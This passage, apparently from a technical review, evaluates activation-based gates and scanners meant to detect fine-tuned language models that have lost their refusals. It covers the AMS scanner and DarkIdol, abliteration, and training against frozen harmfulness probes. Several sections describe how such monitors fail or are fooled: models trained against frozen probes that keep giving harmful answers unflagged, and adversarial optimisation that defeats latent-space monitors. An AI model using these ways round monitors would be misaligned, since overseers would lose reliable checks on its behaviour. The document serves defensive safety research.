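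Joad and colleagues explain their results in a similar way. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. For each category, they ranked 16,384 features by how much more often they were active on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones. At Gemma's layer 20, all 11 categories shared 893 of their top 1,000 features. The real overlap may be smaller, since features far down each list may hardly distinguish the two groups of prompts. But the result is consistent with different kinds of refusal sharing most of their features and adding a few of their own.

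The steering results suggest that several signals feed into what behaves like one decision. A single direction is therefore a good tool for controlling refusals, because pushing hard enough on one signal can determine the decision. Inferring the decision from one signal, as a gate does, is harder. The ablation results are more relevant to gates, and they suggest that reading one signal can miss part of what causes refusals.

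### Harmfulness and refusal

Zhao and colleagues found that models encode mainly harmfulness at the end of the instruction and mainly refusal at the end of the prompt. Only chat-format markers separate these two positions. To test whether refusal depends on the markers, the team removed them and measured how often three models refused harmful requests.

| Model | Refusals with the closing markers | Refusals without them |
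|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 100% | 85.3% |
| Llama-3 8B | 96.0% | 58.9% |
| Qwen2 7B | 98.0% | 81.3% |

The model received the complete request in both cases, so some of the refusal behaviour seems to depend on the markers. Part of the drop may come from using a format the models weren't trained on.

The two directions also differed in how reliably they caused refusals. In Llama-3 8B, adding the harmfulness direction to harmless instructions made the model refuse up to 94% of them, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse up to 100%. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models. Zhao and colleagues suspect that a sense of harm contributes to refusal but isn't always enough to cause it.

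The reply-inversion test, in which a model answers "Certainly" or "No" when asked whether a request could cause harm, separates the harmfulness and refusal directions more sharply. The team added each direction to harmless requests and also subtracted each from harmful ones. Subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "No", as if the model now represented the request as harmless, but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

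The comparison isn't perfectly even. The team applied the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question, but applied the refusal direction to all tokens because it had almost no effect when used on the instruction alone. They also needed different wordings of the question for different models. Even so, the results are hard to explain if both directions represent the same thing.

### Latent Guard and what fine-tuning left in place

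Zhao and colleagues turned the harmfulness signal into a detector called Latent Guard. It takes the activation x at the last token of the instruction and compares it with the means of 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples:

Δ = average over layers of [cos(x, harmful mean) − cos(x, harmless mean)]

Latent Guard classifies the request as harmful if Δ is positive. The next table compares Latent Guard's accuracy with that of Llama Guard 3, a separate 8-billion-parameter model that Meta trained to classify unsafe text. Each cell gives Latent Guard's accuracy first.

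| Type of request | Llama-2 7B | Llama-3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak with an optimised string | 100% / 100% | 91.0% / 99.2% | 100% / 97.8% |
| Jailbreak by persuasion | 41.6% / 0% | 65.0% / 6.8% | 75.0% / 17.8% |
| Jailbreak with a prompt template | 100% / 76.0% | 100% / 50.0% | 53.5% / 91.4% |
| Harmless, but the model refused | 100% / 84.4% | 78.5% / 50.0% | 91.6% / 50.0% |
| Harmful, but the model answered | 93.9% / 45.5% | 59.3% / 37.3% | 54.6% / 59.4% |

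Latent Guard often does better than the dedicated classifier, although it needs no extra model. In the last row, however, it detected only a little over half of the harmful requests that Llama-3 and Qwen2 had answered, so these models did not always represent the harm internally.

It also generalised poorly to unfamiliar data. On ToxicChat, a collection of real user conversations, it detected 34.0% of unsafe inputs with Qwen2 and 31.7% with Llama-3, compared with 47.2% for Llama Guard 3. Adding a few dozen examples of the right kind helped a lot on another test set.

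Zhao and colleagues' fine-tuning result matters most for the gate. They trained a model on between 50 and 400 harmful requests with compliant answers, and it then began to accept harmful requests it hadn't seen in training. Δ on these requests barely changed, even as the number of training examples grew, though they plot this result without giving exact values. They conclude that Latent Guard can withstand this kind of fine-tuning, since it would still classify the requests as harmful.

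Latent Guard can still work after a model stops refusing because it measures something other than refusal. A provider can therefore use it to screen requests, but a release gate that also measured something other than refusal would accept a model that no longer refuses.

The team also took activations at the end of the prompt and subtracted the mean on harmless requests from the mean on harmful ones that the fine-tuned model now accepted. Adding this direction still made the model refuse harmless instructions, though slightly less often when it had trained on more examples. The later layers therefore still responded to the direction, unlike those of model A. Harmful and harmless prompts also still differed along it, although the model now answered both. The team didn't report the projection on the parent's direction, so we don't know whether a gate would have accepted the model.

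### What a mixed direction would read

In the usual extraction, the harmful prompts are ones that the parent refuses, and the harmless prompts are ones that it answers. Harmfulness and refusal change together, so the difference in means may contain both. Suppose that a harmful request adds a vector u to the activation and an intention to refuse adds a vector v. The parent's difference in means is then

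d = u + v

If fine-tuning removes v and leaves u alone, harmful and harmless prompts still differ by u. When u and v are at right angles, the harmful-harmless gap shrinks by the fraction

|v|² / (|u|² + |v|²)

If u is three times as long as v, the fraction is 1/10. A model could then stop refusing entirely and still be just inside the gate's 10% tolerance. If u and v are equally long, the gap halves and the gate blocks the model.

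Joad and colleagues report cosines that allow a rough estimate for Gemma-2 9B. They compared the usual direction with one built from refused and answered harmless prompts, which should differ only in refusal, and found a cosine of about 0.10. In this simple model, the square of the cosine is the fraction of the gap that would disappear, so the gate's reading would fall by only about 1% and the gate would accept the fine-tuned model.

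A direction computed by comparing refused with answered harmful prompts should also isolate refusal, but its cosine with the usual direction was 0.47. That implies a loss of 22%, which the gate would catch. With reference directions from XSTest, a set of harmful prompts and harmless lookalikes, the cosines were 0.39 and 0.68, which imply losses of 15% and 46%.

The estimates disagree partly because refusals of harmless requests seem to differ internally from refusals of harmful ones. Joad and colleagues also found that the direction for refusing harmless requests was less stable. The estimates vary too widely to predict what a gate would do, since some imply a clear false pass and others a clear block.

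Reading the end of the prompt should reduce the problem, since Zhao and colleagues found mostly refusal there, but it may not remove it. Joad and colleagues took their measurements at a chat-format marker just before the answer. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) reports that harmfulness was still detectable at the last token of the prompt in several languages in which models often complied. A gate at that position could therefore still be partly reading harmfulness, and that part of its reading could stay steady while the refusals disappeared.

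## Fine-tuned models in which the reading and the behaviour disagree

Two 2026 studies compared activations with behaviour in a range of real models, with no sign that any had been trained to get past a monitor. Messenger scanned public models and found one that complied with almost every harmful request although its activations looked much like its parent's. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained their own models and found the opposite disagreement, with the refusal directions of their safest models turned far from the parent's.

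### The AMS scanner

Messenger's Activation-based Model Scanner (AMS) checks whether a model still has its safety training. Google's *Introducing AMS* (2026), the post that announced its release, recommends adding it to deployment pipelines "to block unsafe models before they reach production", which is similar to what a fixed-direction gate does.

The scanner has 16 pairs of prompts for each of three concepts: harmful content, prompt injection (instructions that try to override the model's own) and refusal. The prompts in each pair are similar, except that one is harmful. In one pair, for example, one prompt asks how to build an explosive device at home and the other asks how to build a birdhouse. For each concept, the scanner reads the final token and looks for the best layer between 40% and 80% of the network's depth.

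Tier 1 of the scan needs no baseline. It passes a model whose lowest separation across the concepts is above 3.5 pooled standard deviations, gives a warning between 2.0 and 3.5, and rates anything lower as critical. Tier 2 compares the model with a trusted baseline, using limits of 0.8 for the cosine and 20% for the change in separation.

Both tiers extract a new direction from the scanned model, so neither gives the reading of a fixed-direction gate. But one can calculate the gap on the parent's direction from similar quantities. If a fine-tuned model's difference in means has length L′ and a cosine of c with the parent's direction, then

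g = L′ × c

The gap therefore falls if the two groups of prompts move closer together or if the direction turns.

### Fourteen models

Messenger scanned 14 models with 1 to 9 billion parameters and gave each 20 harmful requests from JailbreakBench. A program looked for refusal phrases in the first 250 characters of each answer. The table lists the models by their separation on harmful content. The abliterated models have had their weights edited to suppress the refusal direction, and the uncensored models are fine-tuned models that their makers released as free of refusals.

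| Model | Type | Separation | 95% interval | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 3B | Chat | 8.37 | 3.64 to 7.95 | 30% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Chat | 5.67 | 4.03 to 10.30 | 57% |
| DarkIdol (from Llama-3.1 8B) | Uncensored | 5.45 | 2.36 to 6.08 | 97% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Chat | 4.94 | 2.79 to 6.50 | 38% |
| Gemma-2 2B | Chat | 4.80 | 2.87 to 8.01 | 15% |
| Gemma-2 9B | Chat | 4.66 | 2.91 to 7.21 | 5% |
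| Llama-3.2 1B | Chat | 4.55 | 3.23 to 6.70 | 57% |
| Gemma-2 9B, edited | Abliterated | 4.54 | 2.53 to 6.61 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, edited | Abliterated | 3.33 | 1.82 to 5.27 | 93% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | Chat | 1.39 | 0.95 to 2.74 | 95% |
| Dolphin 2.9.4 | Uncensored | 1.38 | 0.46 to 2.39 | 82% |
| Dolphin 2.9 | Uncensored | 1.32 | 1.22 to 4.08 | 95% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Base | 0.69 | 0.76 to 2.70 | 75% |
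| Llama-3.2 3B | Base | 0.48 | 0.52 to 1.63 | 88% |

Messenger sorts the modifications into four classes by their effect on the activations:

| Modification | Example | Separation | Direction | Detected by, according to Messenger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training removed or never given | Dolphin, base Llama | Collapses | Varies | Both tiers |
| Weight editing that collapses the separation | Edited Llama | Falls to 3.33 | Turns, with a cosine as low as 0.30 | Both tiers |
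| Weight editing that only turns the direction | Edited Gemma | Stays at 4.54 | Turns, with an average cosine of 0.84 | Tier 2 |
| Fine-tuning that changes only behaviour | DarkIdol | Stays at 5.45 | "Preserved" | Neither tier |

The claim that Tier 2 detects the edited Gemma model is doubtful. At the layer where Messenger compared it with its parent, the cosine was 0.83 and the separation had fallen by about 15%, both within the limits. Messenger counts the model as detected because the cosine dropped to 0.70 in some middle layers. But PyPI's *AMS* page, which documents the released tool, gives a looser cosine limit of 0.7, and the model's cosine would be at or above that limit at every layer. The edited model might therefore pass the full scan, even though it complied with all 20 requests and its parent complied with only 5%. This is weak evidence about customers' fine-tuning jobs, since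 the model was made by weight editing, but it shows that refusals can disappear while the direction changes only slightly.

### How well the separation predicted compliance

Across the 14 models, separation and compliance had a Pearson correlation of −0.546 (p = 0.043), so separation accounts for about 30% of the variation in compliance. The Spearman correlation, which uses only the models' rank order, was −0.423 and not statistically significant (p = 0.13).

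In this sample, low separation predicted compliance much more reliably than high separation predicted refusal. All six models with a separation below 3.5 complied with at least 75% of the requests. Among the eight models above 3.5, compliance ranged from 5% to 100%, and its correlation with separation, calculated from the table, was only about −0.14.

Messenger also tested the thresholds by leaving out one model at a time, recalculating them from the other 13 and classifying the model left out. The result matched the model's label for 10 of the 14, but two of the four errors reflect the labels more than the thresholds. Mistral 7B counts as an error because its makers describe it as a chat model, yet it complied with 95% of requests. The edited Llama model counts as one because the scan rated it critical instead of giving a warning, but a critical rating seems fair for a model that complied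 with 93%. The two serious errors were the edited Gemma model and DarkIdol, which both passed.

Sixteen pairs of prompts are also too few for a precise score. To estimate the uncertainty, Messenger resampled the pairs 1,000 times. The median 95% interval was 3.36 standard deviations wide, almost as large as the pass threshold, and 26 of the 42 intervals (three concepts for each of 14 models) included the threshold. The scanner also uses the same prompts to find its direction and to measure the separation, which tends to inflate the score.

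Messenger therefore recommends reporting the lower end of the interval. DarkIdol, which wrongly passed on the original score, would then get a warning at 2.36, while its parent would still pass at 4.03. But the stricter rule would also raise several false alarms. Four ordinary chat models that passed on the original score would get a warning, including Gemma-2 9B, which complied with only 5% of the requests.

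### DarkIdol

DarkIdol is a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1 8B that a user uploaded to Hugging Face. It complied with 97% of the harmful requests, compared with 57% for its parent, yet its separation on harmful content was only 4% lower (5.45 compared with 5.67). Compressing the parent's weights to four bits lowered the separation slightly more, to 5.42.

The scan wouldn't have detected DarkIdol at a different layer either. Messenger repeated the measurement at every layer between 20% and 90% of the depth, and DarkIdol's separation never fell below 4.01. The separation for Dolphin 2.9, which the scan detects easily, never rose above 1.4.

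The later test on harmful requests makes it unlikely that DarkIdol was mislabelled as uncensored, which was still possible when Messenger first published the work in *AMS* (2026). The uploader also claims on Hugging Face's *DarkIdol-Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-1.0-Uncensored* page that version 1.2, which Messenger scanned, refused only one of 520 test questions. Messenger concludes that neither tier can detect this kind of fine-tuning and advises against using the scanner as the only safety gate.

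The compliance figures are rough. A search for refusal phrases counts vague or useless answers as compliance, which may explain why the base models scored 75% and 88%. The parent's 57% is also surprisingly high, given that the chat models Arditi and colleagues tested refused nearly all JailbreakBench requests, though they did not test Llama-3.1 and Messenger used only 20 of the 100 requests. DarkIdol's percentage doesn't quite match Messenger's count of 19 in 20, which is 95%, but the percentages fit a scheme in which a partial answer counts as half. Still, on the same test, DarkIdol was scored as complying with about eight more requests in 20 than its parent, which is consistent with the uploader's claim.

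We also don't know how DarkIdol was trained, because the uploader doesn't say. Messenger suggests, but didn't test, that the changes may be concentrated near the model's output, which would make DarkIdol a real example of model A.

The biggest gap in the evidence is that Messenger describes DarkIdol's refusal direction as preserved but gives no cosine similarity for it. The Tier 2 results cover the parent model, the two abliterated models and Dolphin 2.9, and the layer-by-layer comparison covers only the abliterated models. No published measurement therefore supports the claim that Tier 2 would miss DarkIdol.

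The separations on the other two concepts even suggest that Tier 2 might have caught it:

| Concept | Parent | DarkIdol | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 5.67 | 5.45 | −4% |
| Prompt injection | 3.78 | 5.09 | +35% |
| Refusal | 7.87 | 5.94 | −25% |

Two of the three changes exceed Tier 2's limit of 20%. If the scanner applies the limit to every concept, DarkIdol should fail. But the confidence intervals are wide, so changes of this size could be noise, and a scanner that used them would probably also block many unmodified models.

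A gate with a fixed direction might also have blocked DarkIdol. If the spread within each group of prompts stayed the same, DarkIdol's gap along the parent's direction was 96% of the parent's gap, multiplied by the unknown cosine between the two models' directions. A gate with a 10% tolerance would accept DarkIdol only if that cosine was at least 0.94. With a cosine of 0.85, DarkIdol would meet Tier 2's requirement for the direction, but the gate would block it because its gap would be 18% smaller than the parent's.

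A fixed-direction gate would therefore probably pass DarkIdol wrongly, though this is not proven. Both models are public, so a provider could settle this by running the same set of prompts through each.

### What the scanner may be measuring

The most plausible explanation for DarkIdol is that the scanner mainly measures whether a model recognises harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues found that this recognition can remain after a model stops refusing. The scanner's prompts are suited to measuring recognition, since even the pairs for the refusal concept contrast harmful requests with harmless ones, such as writing malware and writing a program that organises files. None of the concepts compares requests that the model refuses with similar ones that it answers.

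The token position may add to the problem. Messenger's paper mentions the chat format only for the behavioural test. If the scanner runs its prompts as plain text, the final token is the end of the request, where activations mainly reflect harmfulness. The layer may also matter, because the scanner selected layer 16 of 32 in both DarkIdol and its parent, while *HARC* reports that harmfulness and refusal diverge most in the late layers.

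Messenger's detailed results also include a base version of Gemma-2 9B, which is not among the 14 models in the main analysis. Its separation on harmful content was 5.29, higher than the 4.66 of the chat model that Google made from it. In Gemma, at least, harmful and harmless prompts are far apart even without safety training, so the separation can't show whether the safety training is still there. The Llama base models scored below 1, which suggests that the scan is more useful for that family, although DarkIdol is also a Llama model.

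A gate that read the end of the prompt in the chat format would have a better chance of detecting a model like DarkIdol, but Messenger doesn't report that measurement.

### Models that refused more after fine-tuning

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado studied how to keep ordinary fine-tuning from weakening refusals. They trained the chat versions of Mistral 7B and Llama-3 8B on three harmless tasks in sequence, with 5,000 examples each: writing code, summarising German texts and answering science questions. They fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and merged those weights into the model after each task.

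They compared four kinds of training. Task-only training used only the task data. Replay added 500 examples: 350 harmful requests paired with refusals, and 150 suspicious-looking but harmless requests paired with helpful answers. Distillation used the same 500 examples but trained the model to reproduce its parent's output scores on them. Combined training used both replay and distillation.

To measure harmful compliance, the team gave each model 240 requests from HarmBench, a public test set, and had an automated judge grade the answers. They measured over-refusal as the share of 500 harmless but suspicious-looking prompts that a model refused. After every task, they also extracted the refusal direction at the same layer and token position. They reported its cosine with the parent's direction and the length of the difference in means.

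The formula for g uses these quantities, so one can estimate what a fixed-direction gate would have read. The table's last column gives that estimate as a share of the parent's gap. It is approximate because the published cosines and lengths are averages over three task orders.

| Model | Harmful compliance | Over-refusal | Cosine | Length | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, parent | 52.1% | 13.0% | 1 | 2.89 | 100% |
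| Task-only | 69.6% | 3.9% | 0.737 | 2.08 | 53% |
| Replay | 1.0% | 66.4% | 0.718 | 2.44 | 61% |
| Distillation | 46.7% | 18.1% | 0.976 | 2.92 | 99% |
| Combined | 7.1% | 60.5% | 0.960 | 2.85 | 95% |
| Llama-3 8B, parent | 5.8% | 72.4% | 1 | 2.77 | 100% |
| Task-only | 38.3% | 11.1% | 0.891 | 2.43 | 78% |
| Replay | 1.2% | 77.2% | 0.827 | 2.51 | 75% |
| Distillation | 4.9% | 74.9% | 0.995 | 2.79 | 100% |
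| Combined | 1.4% | 72.3% | 0.992 | 2.76 | 99% |

Task-only training made both models more compliant in all six task orders the team tried, although the data were harmless. Llama's final harmful compliance ranged from 19.6% to 52.1% depending on the order.

Replay, by contrast, cut Mistral's harmful compliance by 51.1 percentage points compared with the parent, but raised over-refusal by 53.4 points. Distillation kept Mistral close to its parent, with 5.4 points less harmful compliance and 5.1 points more over-refusal.

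A gate with a tolerance of 10% would correctly block both task-only models. It would also block both replay models, but these are likely false alarms because the models answered almost no harmful requests. A provider might still want to stop the Mistral replay model because it refuses two-thirds of the harmless prompts, but that is a usefulness problem, which the gate isn't meant to detect.

Adjusting the tolerance wouldn't fix this. In Llama, the replay model is safer than the task-only model but has a lower reading, so any tolerance that accepts the replay model also accepts the task-only model. In Mistral, a tolerance between 39% and 47% would separate the two models, but it would also accept the task-only Llama model, whose harmful compliance is more than six times its parent's.

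Some of the drop in the replay models' readings may come from the harmless prompts. The team used the harmless lookalikes from XSTest to extract the direction, and the replay models refused about a quarter of these, compared with 4.8% for their parents. If those prompts moved towards refusal, the gap would shrink even if the harmful prompts didn't move. In the three-entry example, moving the harmless mean from 0 to 1 reduces the gap from 4 to 3. This probably isn't the whole explanation, since the combined Mistral model also refused 17.3% of the XSTest prompts and its gap hardly changed.

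The gate would accept all the distillation and combined models. None of them complied with more harmful requests than its parent, so the gate would produce no false passes in this experiment. But it would accept a Mistral model that complied with 46.7% of harmful requests, because the parent complied with at least as many.

The gate accepted the combined Mistral model, but the result is still a reason to worry about the gate. The model's reading fell by only about 5% while its harmful compliance dropped from 52.1% to 7.1%. A large change in refusals can therefore leave the reading nearly unchanged, even when nobody is trying to keep it steady. In this case the model improved, so the result doesn't show that ordinary training can remove refusals with as little change in the reading.

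### Refusals that no longer depend on the direction

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also tested whether each model's refusals still depended on its own refusal direction. They ablated the direction and measured how many refusals disappeared on 60 harmful prompts that they hadn't used to find it.

| Training | Refusals removed in Mistral 7B | Refusals removed in Llama-3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | 42% | 69% |
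| Replay | 19% | 6% |
| Distillation | 32% | 71% |
| Combined | 30% | 54% |

After replay, Llama refused all 60 prompts, and ablation removed only 6% of those refusals. The results were similar across three random seeds for one task order. In a smaller test on Gemma-2 9B, ablation removed 15% of refusals after replay and 59% after distillation.

Replay therefore seems to have given Llama a way of refusing that makes little use of the direction. This breaks the assumption that a fine-tuned model uses the refusal direction the same way its parent does. A gate would still produce a reading for such a model, but the reading would have little to do with why the model refuses. A provider that mixed refusals into its customers' training data as a safeguard could make its own gate less reliable.

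The team is cautious about this result because they ablated a single direction extracted at one layer, and a direction from another layer might still account for the refusals. They also relied on an automated judge without checking its errors by hand. The Mistral results are weaker evidence because ablation removed fewer than half of the parent model's refusals, which makes Mistral a poor candidate for this type of gate.

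The task-only models behaved differently from the replay models. In Llama, ablation removed 65% of the refusals that remained after task-only training, almost the same share as in the parent. The model refused less often, but its refusals still depended on the direction. In Mistral, ablation slightly increased refusals, but the model had refused only 15% of the prompts before ablation, so this result depends on a few answers.

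### How far the reading is still informative

The two studies differ on which result a provider can trust. In Messenger's sample, a low score was a reliable warning, but a high score gave little information. In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiment, a steady reading was reassuring, but a low one was ambiguous.

The difference comes largely from the models in each study. Messenger included models modified specifically to stop them from refusing, but none given extra training to refuse more. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado included the second kind but not the first. A provider may have customers who make either kind, and how much it can rely on a reading will depend on how many make each.

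Other work supports using the reading as a warning sign. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) fine-tuned five models on harmful data, with and without the SAFEHOLD defence. Without it, the probability of opening an answer with a refusal fell from 0.52–0.92 to 0.03–0.07, and the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts turned by an average of 54.4° (a cosine of about 0.58). With the defence, the direction turned by only 20.4° (a cosine of about 0.94), and the models regained most of the lost probability.

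Checking the direction would have easily detected the undefended models. These models are also evidence against treating DarkIdol as the normal result of harmful fine-tuning, because they show that the harmfulness direction can change along with refusals.

Asif and Amiri provide evidence that refusals can persist when the reading stays steady. Their method, RefusalGuard, penalises changes within the parent's set of refusal directions while the model learns a new task. The resulting models resisted harmful requests about as well as their parents. But the method preserves several directions, which is stricter than keeping one projection steady. It also freezes the parent's weights and trains small modules that adjust the activations, so the parent's layers still process those activations as before. When fine-tuning changes the weights, as it usually does, a steady projection is much weaker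 evidence that the model will refuse.

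## What happens when a model is trained against a fixed detector

A detector's reading is more likely to stop matching the model's behaviour when training optimises the reading itself. The clearest evidence comes from *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), a study from ETH Zurich and Tübingen that aimed to make models safer. It used harmfulness probes as the only safety signal during training, and compared fixed probes with probes that were updated as the model changed.

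### Frozen and updated probes

The team started from two models that comply with harmful requests: Llama-3 8B with its refusals removed by weight editing, and an early Mistral 7B that has no moderation mechanism. They fitted the probes on 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers from a public dataset, using activations from one layer at every answer token. During training, the model generated its own answers and was penalized for each token that a probe did not clearly classify as harmless. A second penalty discouraged changes in how the model handled ordinary requests.

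In the frozen version, the team kept the original probes throughout training. In the updated version, they fitted the existing probes further after every training step, so the probes followed the model's changing activations. In a third version, they discarded the probes at each step and fitted new ones.

StrongREJECT graded the models' answers to 100 JailbreakBench prompts from 0 (harmless) to 1 (most harmful). With frozen probes, the penalty fell to zero while the harmfulness score stayed above 0.40 for both models and every type of probe, so the models still gave harmful answers that the probes no longer flagged. Updated probes reduced the harm substantially.

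The next table gives the scores on 40 other harmful requests. For each run, the team selected the training step with the lowest harmfulness on JailbreakBench among those where the model kept at least 95% of its general ability.

| Model | Before training | Frozen probe | Updated probe | New probe at every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Llama-3 8B, refusals removed | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.10 |

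For comparison, Llama-3 8B with its refusals intact scored 0.09. The frozen probes had some effect, but both models remained far more harmful than the intact model.

Updating the detector mattered more than making it more complex. The team also tried a set of 16 probes with curved boundaries, which flagged a token if any one of them did. When these probes stayed frozen, the two models scored 0.67 and 0.63, slightly worse than with the single probe. Updating the probes as the models trained lowered the scores to 0.01 and 0.05.

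*Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* reports the same contrast, but it appears to be an earlier version of the same work, so it adds no independent support.

### How the frozen probe failed

During training, the activations for harmful and harmless answers shifted roughly together. The frozen probe's average score fell for both groups until the harmful answers lay on the harmless side of the boundary, but the two groups remained separable.

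A one-dimensional example shows why the probe stopped working. Suppose a frozen probe flags any activation with a projection above 2, and harmful answers initially project to 4 and harmless ones to 0. If every projection shifts by −3, harmful answers move to 1 and harmless ones to −3, so the probe flags nothing. The two groups are still 4 apart, so a new probe with a threshold of −1 would separate them perfectly.

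As before, when both means move together, the mean projection changes but the gap does not. The unchanged gap would be accurate in one sense, because these models complied with harmful requests both before and after the training.

A shift like this gains little against an updated probe, because the next update moves the boundary. The updated probes turned by up to about 90 degrees during training. The difference between the group means may not have turned as far. Many boundaries can separate the same two groups, so a classifier's weights can turn more than that difference does.

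The team then fitted new linear probes to the trained models and measured each probe's AUROC. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen harmful example above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. On the models trained with updated probes, the new probes reached 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 on the original models. Results were also close to the originals on a dataset not used for training or evaluation.

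The team concludes that a provider can train a model against probes without necessarily losing the ability to monitor it. But new probes also reached 0.85 to 0.90 on the models that were trained with frozen probes and remained harmful. The new probes therefore separated harmful from harmless text about equally well in models that had become much safer and in models that had not.

This makes sense because the test answers came from a dataset rather than from the models being tested. The AUROC therefore measures how well harmful text is recognised, not how the model behaves. In one example, a model trained with updated probes answered a request involving a bomb with a harmless recipe, and a new probe still gave its highest scores to the word "bomb".

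### What differs from a refusal gate

These probes detect harmfulness in the model's answers, whereas a fixed-direction gate is meant to detect refusal from the prompt, before the model answers. The trainer could also compute gradients through the probes, which show how a small change to each weight would change the probe's score. A customer of a fine-tuning service may not have the access needed to do this.

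The models also started with no refusals to lose. The experiment therefore shows that training can satisfy a fixed detector without fixing the behaviour, but it doesn't show that training can remove refusals while a gate's reading stays steady. But the frozen probes required the activations to cross a boundary, while a gate accepts a model whose reading has hardly moved. It is not obvious which is harder to satisfy.

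There is more direct evidence that monitors of this general type are vulnerable. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey, Serrano et al., 2024; later at ICLR 2026) showed that an adversary can defeat monitors of internal activations by optimising against them.

The models that did become safer pose another problem for a refusal gate, because explicit refusals made up at most 1% of their responses to harmful prompts. Instead, the models reinterpreted the request as something harmless, gave an answer with no usable content, or produced disrupted text, which was especially common in Mistral. A search for refusal phrases, like Messenger's, would count nearly all of these responses as compliance.

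The safety of the models trained with updated probes also hardly depended on a refusal direction. When the team applied an automated tool that finds and removes refusal directions, these models' harmfulness scores changed by only −0.03 to +0.07, while the score of ordinary Llama-3 8B rose from 0.09 to 0.76. As with the replay-trained Llama model of Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, measuring the refusal direction would reveal little about why these models behave safely.

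A more practical objection, for a provider that sells fine-tuning, is that four of the team's safer Llama models all lost their safety after being fine-tuned on 400 harmless conversations. One model's harmfulness score rose from 0.09 to 0.83, while ordinary Llama-3 8B stayed at 0.12 after the same training. The team suggests that the further training overrode an earlier, small update to the weights, but didn't test this.

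### Drift without evasion

A frozen detector can also become less accurate when the training doesn't target it. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, measured this in a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model that its developers had trained to write code by rewarding successful outputs (reinforcement learning).

Their probe, which was unrelated to harm, had to identify a task from the activations at the end of a prompt. Each prompt assigned one-word tasks to several names, added some distracting words, and then asked for one name's task. The probe's accuracy was 0.864 before the reinforcement learning. By the end, the frozen probe's accuracy had fallen to 0.714, while the accuracy of a probe refitted at each stage had fallen to 0.792.

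Refitting therefore recovered about half of the lost accuracy. Ravulapalli and Chadha caution against attributing the remaining loss to lost information, or the recovery to a simple rotation of the representation. Another test in their paper found no clear trend in the accuracy of refitted probes, so the size of the remaining loss is uncertain. The result also comes from a single training run. A probe for refusal might lose accuracy more slowly, as Duan's refusal-compliance probes did.

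Drift has no particular tendency to keep a gate's reading within the tolerance, so a large drift is more likely to cause a false alarm than a false pass. Training against the detector pushes the reading towards a value that passes, which makes a false pass more likely. In both cases a refitted probe outperforms the frozen one, so the gap between them shows only that the activations have changed, not whether anyone meant to mislead the monitor.

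### ProCon

Some defences also include the refusal direction in the training objective, but use it to preserve refusals. One is ProCon (projection constraint), from Du and colleagues. Before training, it records how far each token of the training answers lies along the parent's refusal direction at every layer, and during training it penalises departures from those values. The tokens come from the customer's data, which is mostly harmless, whereas a gate would use harmful prompts.

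The direction turns fastest early in training, so Du and colleagues tried a second version with a strong penalty in the early rounds and none afterwards. A third version added 1,000 safety examples to the training data. They trained three models on reasoning problems and general dialogue, then tested them on two sets of plainly worded harmful requests and four types of jailbreak. The table gives the average share of attacks that succeeded, counting any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success.

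| Training | Llama-2 7B | Llama-3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (parent) | 6.1% | 5.7% | 18.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 61.2% | 71.3% | 69.1% |
| Light constraint throughout | 28.8% | 62.7% | 36.3% |
| Strong constraint early, then none | 20.5% | 37.9% | 33.5% |
| Strong constraint early, with safety examples | 12.9% | 9.2% | 17.6% |

The constraint helped in every case, but by very different amounts. In Llama-3, applying it lightly throughout prevented only a small part of the damage. The best results also depended on the safety examples. Adding these examples without the constraint brought Llama-2 down to 35.3%, so the two measures worked better together than either did alone. Du and colleagues don't give this comparison for the other two models, so we can't tell how much of those models' improvement came from the constraint.

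When the training data for Llama-2 also included harmful examples, attacks succeeded 67.1% of the time with ordinary fine-tuning, 56.0% with the light constraint and 15.2% with the full method. The light constraint alone was therefore a weak defence against a customer with harmful data.

Keeping the projection steady at only the last layer preserved refusals less well than keeping it steady at all layers. Attack success in Llama-2 was 48.3% with the last-layer constraint and 28.8% with the all-layer constraint. The corresponding rates were 69.7% and 62.7% in Llama-3, and 46.1% and 36.3% in Qwen2. This result is relevant to gates that read a single layer, although the comparison covers only the last one.

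The light constraint barely affected task accuracy, which was 66.2% in Llama-2 compared with 66.0% for ordinary fine-tuning. A strong constraint throughout training reduced successful attacks further, but the model also learned less from the task data. Applying the strong constraint only in the early rounds avoided most of that loss but required about four extra rounds of training for the two Llama models and about sixteen for Qwen2. Including the safety examples roughly halved the number of extra rounds.

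### RefusalGuard

RefusalGuard, Asif and Amiri's method that constrains several directions, had much stronger safety results. After training with RefusalGuard on a handful of harmful examples, Llama-3.1 8B gave harmful responses to 0.9% to 2.0% of requests across three test sets, compared with 69% to 75% after ordinary LoRA fine-tuning.

Models trained with RefusalGuard were safer but less accurate than those trained with LoRA. In the same experiment, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was 67.0% with RefusalGuard and 76.0% with LoRA. The accuracy gap was smaller when the training data were harmless. On medical questions, RefusalGuard reached 77.5% and LoRA 79.2%, while attack success was 4.0% to 5.2% with RefusalGuard and 33% to 38% with LoRA.

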